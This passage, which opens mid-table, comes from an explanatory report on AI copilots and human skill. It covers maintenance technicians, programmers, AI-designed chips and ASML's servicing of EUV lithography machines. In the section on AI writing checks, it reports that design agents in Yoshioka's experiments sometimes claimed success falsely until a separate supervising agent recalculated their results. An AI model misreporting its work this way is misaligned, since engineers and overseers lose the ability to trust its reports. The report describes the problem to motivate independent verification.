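| Steps in a fixed order | 337 | 83 | 329 | 207 |
| Later steps depend on a temperature reading | 396 | 19 | 378 | 106 |
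| Two sequences at the same time | 490 | 44 | 435 | 294 |

These falls exaggerate how much the students forgot, because a few wrong steps can leave the plant producing nothing, and because the researchers compared each student's best attempt after training with the first attempt two weeks later. The error rates are a better guide. Students without a refresher made 11 to 27 percent of the possible mistakes after training, depending on the version, and 53 to 67 percent two weeks later.

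Without a refresher, output fell most, by about 95 percent, in the version where students had to read a temperature and choose what to do next. That version is the closest to fault-finding, and refreshers helped least there. Students in that version who had only done exercises about the procedure, such as putting its steps in order, produced less than a liter on average. Across all three experiments, practicing on the simulator prevented more mistakes than a single test under pressure did.

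A working technician would probably forget more slowly than students with two hours of training. Frank and Kluge warn that their results cover novices over weeks, not experienced staff over years. *Procedural skill retention and decay*, a review that pools many studies, estimates that people lose half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months without using a skill, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. An out-of-practice technician might therefore still work quickly but get more diagnoses wrong.

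Starting a plant from memory also differs from finding a fault. Most real plants have written procedures, which would have helped the students a great deal, but no manual lists every fault. The experiments are therefore better evidence about rarely used emergency procedures than about diagnosis. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, including Kluge, note that researchers still know little about which refreshers work in highly automated industries.

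### Learning with the answer at hand

A technician who uses an AI assistant still encounters faults, and she could learn from the diagnosis she sees each time. The most detailed experiment on whether people do learn this way comes from programming, where debugging follows much the same steps as repairing a machine.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

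The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think that resolving those errors taught people to debug. Scores also varied with how people used the AI. Four programmers who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors scored 24 percent and took 31 minutes, the lowest score and the longest time. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors scored 65 percent in 22 minutes. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

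The finding about errors should carry over to technicians, because a copilot that identifies the fault prevents the wrong guesses that beginners learn from. The size of the effect may differ, because beginners in this work can't learn as freely from mistakes even without AI. A programmer can rerun broken code in seconds, but a technician who tries the wrong repair may damage the machine or keep a production line idle. The experiment lasted about an hour and measured learning, so it can't show whether experts get worse after they start using AI. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents that need less input from people than their chat assistant did.

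Programmers' accounts agree with the experiment, though people are poor judges of what they have learned. Programmers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without* (2026) reported that when they used AI, they read less documentation and learned either fewer new programming languages or learned them more superficially. Most participants in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, said that learning through AI tends to be shallower. In 12 of its 13 accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues for questions about how to write something, while the seniors still answered questions about project rules and design. On a maintenance crew, newcomers often get to see an expert at work by asking small how-to questions.

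*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that in controlled experiments, people repeatedly do better work with AI, but their ability to work without it afterward is unchanged or lower. These results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. The paper also argues that data on AI use in workplaces shows what workers get done, not what they learn. The 25 percent saving in Siemens's pilots, for example, would look the same whether the technicians were getting better or worse at diagnosing faults.

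### Instructions over the workbench

Studies of hands-on work are more encouraging. Many test augmented reality (AR), in which a headset or projector lays instructions over the object someone is working on. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026) reports that AR guidance makes assembly and maintenance faster and more accurate than paper or screen instructions. AR training improves results by about 0.6 standard deviations, which means the average AR trainee does better than about 73 percent of those taught in other ways. There is little evidence on how long the knowledge lasts.

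In *Evaluating virtual reality and augmented reality training for industrial maintenance and assembly*, Gavish, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested expert technicians. Those who trained with AR took longer than a control group but left fewer errors unsolved when they did the real task. *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work* (2020) compared projected instructions with a personal trainer and a paper manual over several sessions and found only small training benefits. Earlier studies had found that people work faster while such instructions stay on, so a system can help with daily work even if it teaches little.

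*From Following to Understanding* (Zhang, Yan and Suzuki, 2025) looked at why. Sixteen novices wore a headset that gave them step-by-step instructions for making coffee and wiring a small circuit. Thirteen said that clear instructions led them to carry out steps automatically. One set the scale to zero without realizing he would use it to measure the water. For one of the two tasks, each person also saw short questions about why a step mattered or what would happen if they did it differently. These questions raised scores on a later quiz by 0.66 standard deviations.

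The tasks in these experiments all had a known procedure, which a technician facing an unexplained breakdown doesn't have. None of the experiments tested how well technicians diagnose faults without a copilot after months of using one, which would be the most useful evidence on this question.

### What copilots can add

The best-known evidence in favor of AI assistants comes from customer support, where an agent hears a symptom and has to find the cause. According to Shen and Tamkin's review of earlier work, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved by 15 percent on average. Less experienced workers tended to gain most. For a fab or power company that can't find enough skilled technicians, a tool that makes beginners useful sooner could keep equipment running that would otherwise stand idle. But the gain was measured while agents were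 using the assistant, so it isn't by itself evidence of what they had learned.

Novices don't always benefit most from AI help. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) describes a field experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for Instacart, a grocery delivery service, in which experience was critical in determining who benefited from AI guidance. A technician also needs some experience to recognize a bad suggestion, although diagnosing a chiller is very different from picking groceries.

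Copilots can also preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff retire. Siemens proposes using AI to search maintenance records for common problems and the repairs that worked, so that less experienced staff can look them up. Microsoft suggests that a technician who is stuck could use its copilot to find and call the right expert, and that the technician's employer could add transcripts of these calls to its maintenance database. These transcripts seem more promising than maintenance records for preserving tacit knowledge, because experts explain things aloud that they would never write in a log, such as the faint change in sound that made them suspect a bearing.

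Siemens says its copilot "retains all knowledge forever", but it can retain at most the knowledge that somebody recorded. People also need to be able to use the archive when the AI is switched off. A plain, indexed collection of past faults and repairs would still help them, but thousands of raw transcripts would not, because only an AI can search them quickly enough.

A company might argue that it doesn't need technicians who can work unaided if the copilot is always available. To protect against a lost internet connection or a supplier's failure, it could sensibly keep a spare copilot on its own computers, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models that McCabe and colleagues tested weren't good enough, naming the right fault first time in only 13 to 15 percent of cases. But when the researchers kept a list of the faults each model had already ruled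 out, the largest became about as efficient as a small commercial model. A spare copilot might still make the same mistakes as the main one, and it doesn't help people who want to do without AI altogether.

### Designs that leave people able to work alone

Whether a copilot builds a technician's skill probably depends most on who has to think of the next test. Aquant's assistant suggests the questions, so a technician can find the cause without thinking of any herself. A copilot could instead ask for her diagnosis and proposed test first, then show its own and explain any difference. She would still benefit from its knowledge and would also find out when she was wrong.

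A welding trainer also leaves all the work to the learner and corrects it. *WeldAR* (Xu, Purnamasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset built into a welding helmet that shows learners, as they weld, whether their speed, distance and angles are right. In a study of 24 novices, people made better welds after this training than after video instruction, even with the feedback turned off. The result supports the method, but welding is a physical skill, so it doesn't prove that the method works for diagnosis.

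Designs like these may be hard to sell. In Zhang and colleagues' circuit task, people who were asked to reflect rated their own understanding at 3 out of 5, while those who just followed the steps rated theirs at 4, even though the reflection questions improved quiz scores overall. Technicians could well prefer the copilot that teaches them less, which would also give their employers faster repairs. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, warns that AI speeds up senior engineers but can hurt younger workers, who benefit from working with experts. He wants organizations to design AI around skill development from the start.

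Employers could use some of the time that copilots save for practice without them. If a technician spends 20 hours a week on breakdowns and a copilot saves 25 percent of that, a half-hour practice session would take up a tenth of the five hours saved. A supervisor could also plant a harmless fault in spare equipment every few months and count how many tests each technician needs to find it unaided. If the count rises from year to year, the technicians are losing the skill, even if the site's repair times are still improving.

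## Understanding chips that machines design and check

Chip design happens almost entirely on computers, so AI can take it over before robot hands improve. AI agents have already produced complete processor layouts from less than a page of instructions. Engineers can check whether such a layout works without knowing why, which may be enough until a chip fails and somebody has to find the cause.

### From specification to layout

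Engineers design a digital chip in stages, using electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of the chip into a layout and check it.

| Stage | What it produces | Who does it without AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A document that sets out what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power | Engineers |
| Hardware code | Text, in a language such as Verilog, that describes how data moves through the chip on each tick of its clock | Engineers |
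| Logic synthesis | A netlist, which lists the logic gates and their connections | EDA software, with settings from engineers |
| Placement and routing | A layout, which gives every gate a position and every wire a path | EDA software, with settings from engineers |
| Release to manufacture, or tape-out | The final layout file, which goes to a fab | Engineers approve it |

Verification means checking before manufacture that a design does what its specification says. It continues through all these stages. Engineers write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip and compare its outputs with the right answers. They also write assertions, rules the design must never break, such as a rule that two parts of the chip must not write to the same memory cell at once.

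Mistakes are expensive because nobody can patch a finished chip's circuits the way a software company patches an app. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing an advanced chip to market at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months. By common estimates, more than half of that money goes on verification.

### A proof that explains nothing

Knowing why a design works, checking that it works, and repairing it when it doesn't are different abilities. A circuit with three inputs is enough to show the difference.

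Suppose the specification asks for a majority vote. The output should be 1 when at least two of the inputs *a*, *b* and *c* are 1. An engineer writes this in the obvious way:

*y* = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*) OR (*b* AND *c*)

The synthesis software returns a circuit that looks quite different. This circuit compares *a* with *b* and outputs *c* if they differ or *a* if they agree.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Engineer's version | Software's version |
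|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (passes on *a*) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (passes on *a*) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (passes on *c*) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (passes on *c*) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (passes on *c*) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (passes on *c*) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (passes on *a*) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (passes on *a*) |

The outputs match in all eight rows, which proves the two circuits do the same thing. This is a formal equivalence check. A real tool can't list every row, because a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 128 inputs and so 2¹²⁸ rows, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Instead, it connects the two outputs to a gate that gives 1 only when they differ. A program called a SAT solver then looks for an input that makes this gate give 1. If the solver proves there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

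A separate check extracts the transistors and wires from the finished layout and confirms that they form the circuit in the netlist. Together, the two checks prove that the layout computes what the hardware code describes.

Neither check shows why the software's version works, which is that *c* has the deciding vote when *a* and *b* disagree. An engineer can run the check without knowing this, but knowing it helps a great deal with repairs. Suppose someone swaps two wires, so that the circuit passes on *a* when *a* and *b* differ and *c* when they agree. The check now fails and reports an example, such as inputs 1, 1, 0, which give 0 instead of 1. An engineer who knows about the deciding vote will see the swapped wires almost at once, while anyone else has to search the circuit, and a processor may have millions of gates.

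An equivalence check also can't catch mistakes in the hardware code it starts from. If the engineer had misread the specification, the proof would still have succeeded. But the check is much stronger than a testbench, which tries only some of the possible inputs. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) cites a result in which 44.2 percent of AI-written designs that had passed their testbenches failed formal equivalence checking.

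### Early designs that no person drew

Google brought machine-designed layouts to wide attention in 2021. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that an AI system trained by trial and reward could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, with layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers. But when Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method in 2023, they found that older techniques often did better. Google's researchers replied that the rebuilt version had skipped the training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. The journal *Nature* attached a warning to Google's paper in 2023, then removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum.

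Ordinary tools could check whether the layouts were correct, so the dispute was over whether they were better. Google then used the method, later named AlphaChip, in chips it manufactured. Moving a block doesn't change what a chip computes, so Google's engineers still knew how their chips worked even if they couldn't explain why a block was in a particular corner.

Two later projects left people with less information for understanding the designs. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a processor that software generated in under five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a person writing any hardware code. The processor ran the Linux operating system and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

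In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University reported on software that takes the radio behavior an engineer wants and designs metal shapes that produce it. The shapes look random, and Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also said that human designers still had to correct some of the software's errors. Engineers can check one of these shapes by simulating it and measuring a finished chip, but adjusting it is harder. An engineer knows which part of a conventional antenna to lengthen to lower the frequency, but with a random-looking shape she would probably have to run the software again.

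### Agents that run the whole flow

Design Conductor, built by the startup Verkor, covers nearly all the stages. In December 2025, Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word specification for a small processor. In 12 hours, it wrote the hardware code and testbenches and produced a layout that would run at 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the 1.6 they had asked for. They compared the processor's speed to a 2011 Intel laptop chip's. The layout used an academic model of a manufacturing process. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, nobody had fabricated the chip when the news came out.

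The agent could find and explain its own mistakes. In one test, the processor jumped to a new place in its program but still carried out an instruction it had fetched before the jump. The agent traced the wrong value back through the simulation, one clock tick at a time, and concluded that the logic for discarding such instructions was broken. It was weaker at judging designs. It once reasoned, wrongly, that fewer lines of code would make the chip faster. When the specification didn't limit the number of clock ticks per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. For these reasons, Krishna and colleagues think experienced human architects are still critical.

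In May, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) reported in *Design Conductor 2.0* that a new version of Design Conductor had designed an AI accelerator in 80 hours. They mapped it onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can rewire after manufacture. In August, another startup, Architect Labs, announced that its AI had designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, working from a specification by two human architects. Redwood also runs on an FPGA. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie (2026) calls the project "a prototype and a projection."

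Established vendors sell similar agents. Cadence, one of the largest EDA companies, announced one in June 2026 that it described as "Level 5", a label with no agreed meaning. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that ends at Level 4, where AI runs the entire flow and people only state what they want. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists products from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, all of which offer agents that both write hardware code and help verify it.

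Zang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no agent built on a language model had completed the tape-out of an industrial chip without human help. Smaller designs have since gone to manufacture. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a processor for which AI agents wrote all the hardware code. He submitted it in August to Tiny Tapeout, a service that lets hobbyists and researchers share the cost of a production run. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) reports on eleven designs from a student competition that passed the checks required for fabrication. It concludes that the AI did not design a correct chip by itself, because students directed it and each revision had to pass checks by conventional tools. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a finished chip works, and all these designs are far smaller than the chips in an AI data center.

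### A worsening record

Most chips fail the first time even when people lead the work. "First-silicon success" means that the first version a fab makes is good enough to go into production. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey run with Wilson Research Group, found that only 5 percent of participants working on custom chips reported it, compared with 14.4 percent in 2024. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs. The 2024 and 2026 figures are comparable because the organizers recruited people in the same way both years, but they used a different method before 2024.

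The survey also covered AI in verification for the first time. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8 percent of all participants used AI beyond pilot projects, mostly to find the causes of failures and to write tests. Only 9.0 percent described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work. The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning methods, so the 82.8 percent figure doesn't show how many teams use agents like Verkor's.

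The study doesn't support blaming AI for the fall in first-silicon success, because it has no earlier figures on AI use for comparison and many participants were working on processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presented the results, doesn't attribute the fall to any single cause. He thinks complexity has changed, because more failures now come from firmware, power, security and the way these interact with the circuits. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail when its parts work together under real conditions, even if every block is correct and every formal check passes.

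A failure like that is hard to repair with checks alone, because each part passes its own check. Someone has to understand how the parts affect one another. The results also show that human verification is a low baseline to improve on. An AI that catches more faults than today's teams could make chips better while reducing the number of people who can diagnose them.

### Haven't engineers always worked this way?

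Engineers stopped drawing most layouts by hand in the 1980s, when placement and synthesis software took over. Today's chips have billions of transistors, and no one knows what each one is for. Youngman and colleagues describe the history of chip design as a series of such steps, each of which made engineers faster but let them see less of the levels below. If the industry has managed for forty years without understanding its chips transistor by transistor, AI agents might just be the next step.

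People may not need to understand every level of a chip, but engineers did understand one level, the hardware code. They wrote it, and when a chip failed they could usually trace the fault to a line that a colleague had written and could explain. That code specifies what the chip should do. Synthesis software only translates it into a circuit, and an equivalence check can confirm that the circuit matches the code.

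AI agents make choices that engineers used to make. Verkor's 219 words left the agent to choose the multiplier's design and how results pass between instructions. Architect Labs went further with Frostbite, a new kind of processor that it described in November and that exists only in simulation. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that people chose the test programs and the agents did most of the rest. The design includes a feature nobody had asked for, in which idle parts of the chip take work from busy parts nearby and switch off if there is none to take.

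People can still understand AI-written designs. The designs use ordinary hardware languages, and an agent can explain its reasoning better than any synthesis tool. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had agents design a circuit that converts analog signals to digital ones. The best design lost 8 decibels of signal quality once the simulation included the electrical effects of its wiring. The agent removed these effects one at a time and traced the loss to longer wires to some capacitors, which distorted the weight of each bit. It rearranged the capacitors in rings, predicted a signal quality of 63.9 decibels and got 63.6. Yoshioka notes that human designers would have recognized all the causes his agents found.

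His experiment also shows how much the agents still drew on human work. The best design came from an agent given a cleaned-up version of one of his earlier circuits. Two agents started without such a circuit. One of them, given only a specification, got stuck and still missed the target after receiving four pieces of human advice and help from a stronger AI.

The harder problem is finding time to read what the agents write. Hickey's agents wrote 22,679 lines of hardware code, and he reports that the processor and its software were developed in seven days. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 113 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to read the hardware code alone. Hickey chose not to read the proofs. Youngman and colleagues ranked 46 published systems and found that their autonomy was growing faster than their explainability, though the rankings are the researchers'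 own judgments.

### When AI also writes the checks

Checking protects people from errors in a design they don't understand only if the check is independent of the design. Suppose a designer misreads a requirement in 5 percent of projects, and a separate verification team misses such an error one time in ten. The error then gets through in 0.5 percent of projects. If one AI writes both the design and the tests from the same misreading, the tests will be written to accept the design's wrong answer. The error could then get through in all 5 percent of projects, ten times as often.

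AI is also worse at writing checks than at writing designs. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that took a small processor system from a written specification to a layout that passed its physical checks, without human help. The agent also wrote assertions for 83 existing designs, but these caught only 18.3 percent of the defects that the researchers then planted in the designs. The underlying DeepSeek model alone caught 10.2 percent, and a stronger model might do better. Youngman and colleagues found the same gap elsewhere, with leading systems scoring above 95 percent on standard code-writing tests but no higher than 34 percent on tasks such as writing assertions and testbenches.

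Design agents can also wrongly report success. Yoshioka's sometimes did, so he had a supervising agent recalculate their results from the raw data. In one case, a quirk in a tool had inflated the reported signal quality to 67 decibels. The true figure was below 58, and the specification required 60. The supervisor was also an AI, which suggests that one AI can check another if the checker works separately and doesn't rely on the designer's own report.

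Hickey relied on mathematical proof. His agents had to submit their proofs to a small program that accepts only valid ones, and he checked whether the statements they had proved were the ones he wanted. As he puts it, "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves." The method covered only part of the chip. In the version he measured, 288 of the 902 storage elements came from code generated under these proofs, and agents wrote the rest in the ordinary way. Hickey has worked on formal proof for decades, and he doesn't claim that others could repeat his results. A company that copied his method would need people who can tell when a formal statement is subtly wrong, and few people can.

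As a different safeguard, Design Conductor compared its processor with Spike, a simulator that engineers had built for the same instruction set. A truly new design has no such reference until somebody writes one, and if an AI writes it, people again have to trust the AI.

*What the Architect Owns*, a chapter of a forthcoming book on AI in computer architecture, leaves the human architect with control over the standards of evidence and the power to reject a design. This seems the right division of work, but an architect who can't judge the evidence will approve whatever passes the checks. Yoshioka expects a golden age for "designers who know what to verify." Krishna and colleagues expect agents to take over most of the routine work with tools, but many engineers learn what to verify by doing that work.

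### Repairing a design with the AI switched off

AI is starting to help with repair as well. When a simulated chip fails, engineers may have to search through terabytes of recorded signals. In *Back to the Future*, Yang, Lobov and Karpati (2026) built agents that turn these recordings into a database and answer questions about it. The agents answered 95.33 percent of 150 questions correctly. Many questions were simple, such as what value a signal had at a given moment. Accuracy fell to 87.5 percent when the agents had to find the code behind a signal.

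Diagnosis is harder for models that a company can run on its own computers. Yoshioka tested two of them on six design tasks. The better one, Kimi K3, passed five, but neither could find the cause of a fault from its symptoms.

A company with a working AI may regenerate a chip design instead of repairing it. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on Redwood, describes how the AI regenerates and rechecks the hardware within 48 hours when the specification changes, not counting the longest runs on the whole chip. But each new version may differ from the one that engineers had begun to understand. If they then had to work without AI, they would have a large body of code and no human author who could explain it.

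Losing this skill would do less immediate harm than losing the ability to run a grid, because a design doesn't wear out. Fabs could keep making existing chips for years even if nobody could design a new one, and companies could return to older designs that people wrote and still understand. People would need the skill urgently if a serious flaw turned up in chips already in use, or if a fab had to change its process and the old layouts no longer fit. A chipmaker could test whether it still has the skill by asking a small team to fix a design with a known bug, using ordinary EDA software but no AI agents.

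## Servicing the lithography machines that print advanced chips

ASML's EUV machines wear out, and every chipmaker that uses them relies on ASML's engineers to help keep them running. Those engineers in turn rely on suppliers for some of the hardest repairs. The engineers who do this work use their skills every day, but there aren't many of them, and most work for ASML.

### Light from exploding tin

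A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material, much as a projector throws a slide onto a screen. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 193 nanometers or more, while EUV machines use 13.5. Lamps can't produce such light and lasers can't produce it directly, as ASML's *Our business strategy* explains, so the machine makes and steers it in four steps:

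1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a near-vacuum.
2. A laser flattens each droplet, then hits it again. The tin turns into a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light.
3. A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it toward more mirrors.
4. These mirrors bounce the light off a patterned plate, the reticle, and shrink the image onto the wafer, which sits on a moving table.

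Nearly every material, including air and glass, absorbs EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML and the German optics company Zeiss developed the mirrors, which have more than 100 thin layers.

The latest commercial machines hit 60,000 tin droplets a second, or more than five billion in a day of continuous running. Hydrogen gas sweeps most of the tin debris away, but some settles on the collector. The droplet generator's fine nozzle can also clog. Even a clean mirror of this kind reflects only about 70 percent of the light that reaches it, so just under 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) is left after ten mirrors. If each mirror reflected 69 percent instead, the wafer would receive about 13 percent less light and each exposure would take longer.

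Heat can spoil the pattern too. In ASML's *Financial performance*, finance chief Roger Dassen writes that a change of a thousandth of a degree may have huge implications for work at nanometer accuracy. ASML's lithography systems collect data from over 100,000 sensors and actuators (devices that move parts of the machine), which gives engineers many readings to check when they look for a fault.

### What a service visit involves

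Suppose the light in one machine dims over several weeks. The collector may be dirty, the laser may have drifted, or the droplets may be slightly off target. According to ASML's *CS*, a job posting for an EUV field service engineer in Taichung, Taiwan, the engineer gathers the machine's data, decides on a first approach and tries it. If she can't solve the problem, she packages the data and hands it to a more specialized team.

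If the collector is causing the problem, she schedules the replacement with the fab and gets the new mirror, tools and instructions ready. She then stops the light source, lets gas into the vacuum chamber, replaces the mirror and pumps the chamber out again. Before production restarts, she checks the light and prints test patterns to make sure everything lines up. According to ASML, a stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros per minute. At €3,000 a minute, a 12-hour stop would cost about €2.2 million.

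Many of the parts engineers remove go back to ASML for repair. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a 90 percent reuse rate for parts returned from customers and its own factory. An engineer at the fab may therefore be an expert at finding and replacing a bad module without knowing how to rebuild it. ASML stores spare parts near its customers and says it fulfills more than 99 percent of requests within 24 hours. If those deliveries stopped, even the best field engineer could do little once the local stock ran out.

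### Who helps when the engineer on site is stuck

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| The chipmaker's own staff | Run the machine and do routine maintenance, after training from ASML |
| ASML's first-line engineers | Service the machine at the fab, replace parts and fix common faults |
| ASML's second-line engineers | Take on faults the first line can't solve, each specializing in one or more modules |
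| ASML's regional network, and specialists at its headquarters in the Netherlands | Supply skills that the local team lacks |
| Suppliers such as TRUMPF, which makes the laser | Repair what ASML's engineers can't |

Edison Alameda, a second-line engineer in Chandler, Arizona, specializes in positioning, which includes the tables that carry the wafer and the reticle. His day starts at seven with a report on problems from the previous 12 hours. When a machine is down, first-line engineers work on it while he studies its data remotely, and he asks the chipmaker for more time only when he can justify it. ASML says local staff resolve about 95 percent of issues.

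TRUMPF and ASML divide work on the laser in a similar way. Schilling interviewed Martin Sauter, TRUMPF's head of service for these lasers, in *The reliability of our products is crucial*, which TRUMPF published. Sauter said TRUMPF trains ASML's employees to carry out over 95 percent of service actions themselves. TRUMPF's specialists make the remaining repairs and advise ASML by phone within 30 minutes when it needs more help. TRUMPF has more than 500 people in this service network, who also install the lasers.

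Even if local engineers can fix most faults, the few they can't fix could affect many machines within a year. Suppose a machine has 20 faults a year, and the local team has a 5 percent chance of failing to fix each one. The chance that the team fixes all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Without outside help, nearly two machines in three would have at least one unsolved fault by the end of the year. Some of them would still work, perhaps more slowly, and a fab could take parts from one machine to repair another, but its output would fall.

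### Ten thousand people and a year of training

ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, nearly a quarter of its workforce. They look after thousands of machines, most of them older types, and some employees tune machines rather than repair them. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Even if all 10,000 worked shifts spread evenly across the week, fewer than 2,400 would be on duty at once worldwide.

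New engineers learn much of the work on the job. Whoever takes the Taichung post must spend the first year training this way in Kaohsiung, also in Taiwan. The employer already asks for a technical degree or equivalent experience, so the year is for learning what a degree doesn't teach, including tacit knowledge. The engineer also needs legal authorization to work with technology under US export controls. American law therefore affects who can learn this trade in Taiwan.

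ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose 26.2 percent in 2025 to €8.2 billion, a quarter of its total sales. The company had more machines in use, some customers used theirs more heavily, and more customers bought upgrades. An upgrade can make a machine faster without fixing anything, so repair work may have grown more slowly than these sales.

In January, ASML (2026) forecast further growth in this business and said it was investing in people to support it. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports that total sales in the third quarter rose by more than half from a year earlier, to €11.66 billion, and that upgrades of installed machines did surprisingly well. Some customers already wanted to place orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML will need more service engineers for years, and the machines break often enough for those engineers to maintain their repair skills.

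### What AI already diagnoses

ASML uses AI to predict and diagnose failures. Its engineers can use chatbots to search the company's knowledge base, and it is developing AI agents to help find root causes. But ASML says that newer and more complex systems such as EUV still rely heavily on human expertise, and that its engineers check the AI's output against physical rules.

EUV machines are still new, but as ASML collects more records of which readings came before which failures, AI could take over more of the diagnosis. Second-line engineers are probably the most exposed to this, because much of their work is studying data remotely. First-line engineers would still do the physical repairs but would have fewer specialists to learn from.

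ASML's second-line engineers now learn from one another in weekly sessions, from libraries of past knowledge, and from colleagues in Taiwan, South Korea and Europe. A chatbot can find an old solution in those libraries faster than a person can, but when a machine fails in a new way, somebody has to work out the solution before anyone can add it to the library.

ASML has good reasons to automate as much of this work as it can. Training an engineer for a post like the one in Taichung takes a year, and customers are buying machines quickly. Service and upgrades also cost the company €4.0 billion in 2025, about half of what it earned from them. For now, AI that helps each engineer look after more machines may prevent a shortage of engineers without weakening anyone's skills. The danger would come later if ASML stopped training people to diagnose faults without AI.

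### Withdrawing service from China

Export controls partly test what happens when a maker stops servicing its machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure, and Chinese fabs bought DUV machines instead. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that more than 300 DUV machines bought since 2024 are thought to be running in China.

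Chinese engineers use this older equipment to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing wafers several times per layer. The method costs more and yields fewer working chips. It also makes maintenance more important. A layer that takes four exposures instead of one needs roughly four times as much machine time, so every breakdown costs the fab more.

The Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines in 2023. In *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, van Gerven (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew certain ASML licenses when they expired at the end of 2024. These licenses let the company maintain and supply parts for its best DUV machines in China. The United States had already barred its own toolmakers from servicing their most advanced equipment there. ASML evidently kept doing some servicing in China, because estimates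 of what a ban would cost it in 2026 usually include $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue.

In April 2026, American lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Servicing covers repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal (2026) in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*.

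The MATCH Act is close to passing but isn't law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the MATCH Act among the three and says Scott's was the last approval they needed to be included in the defense bill. Negotiators have softened the act's original ban on servicing, so ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

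The Dutch government objects to a U.S. bill that would govern Dutch exports. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch government at a meeting on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a direct interest because Zeiss and TRUMPF are German.

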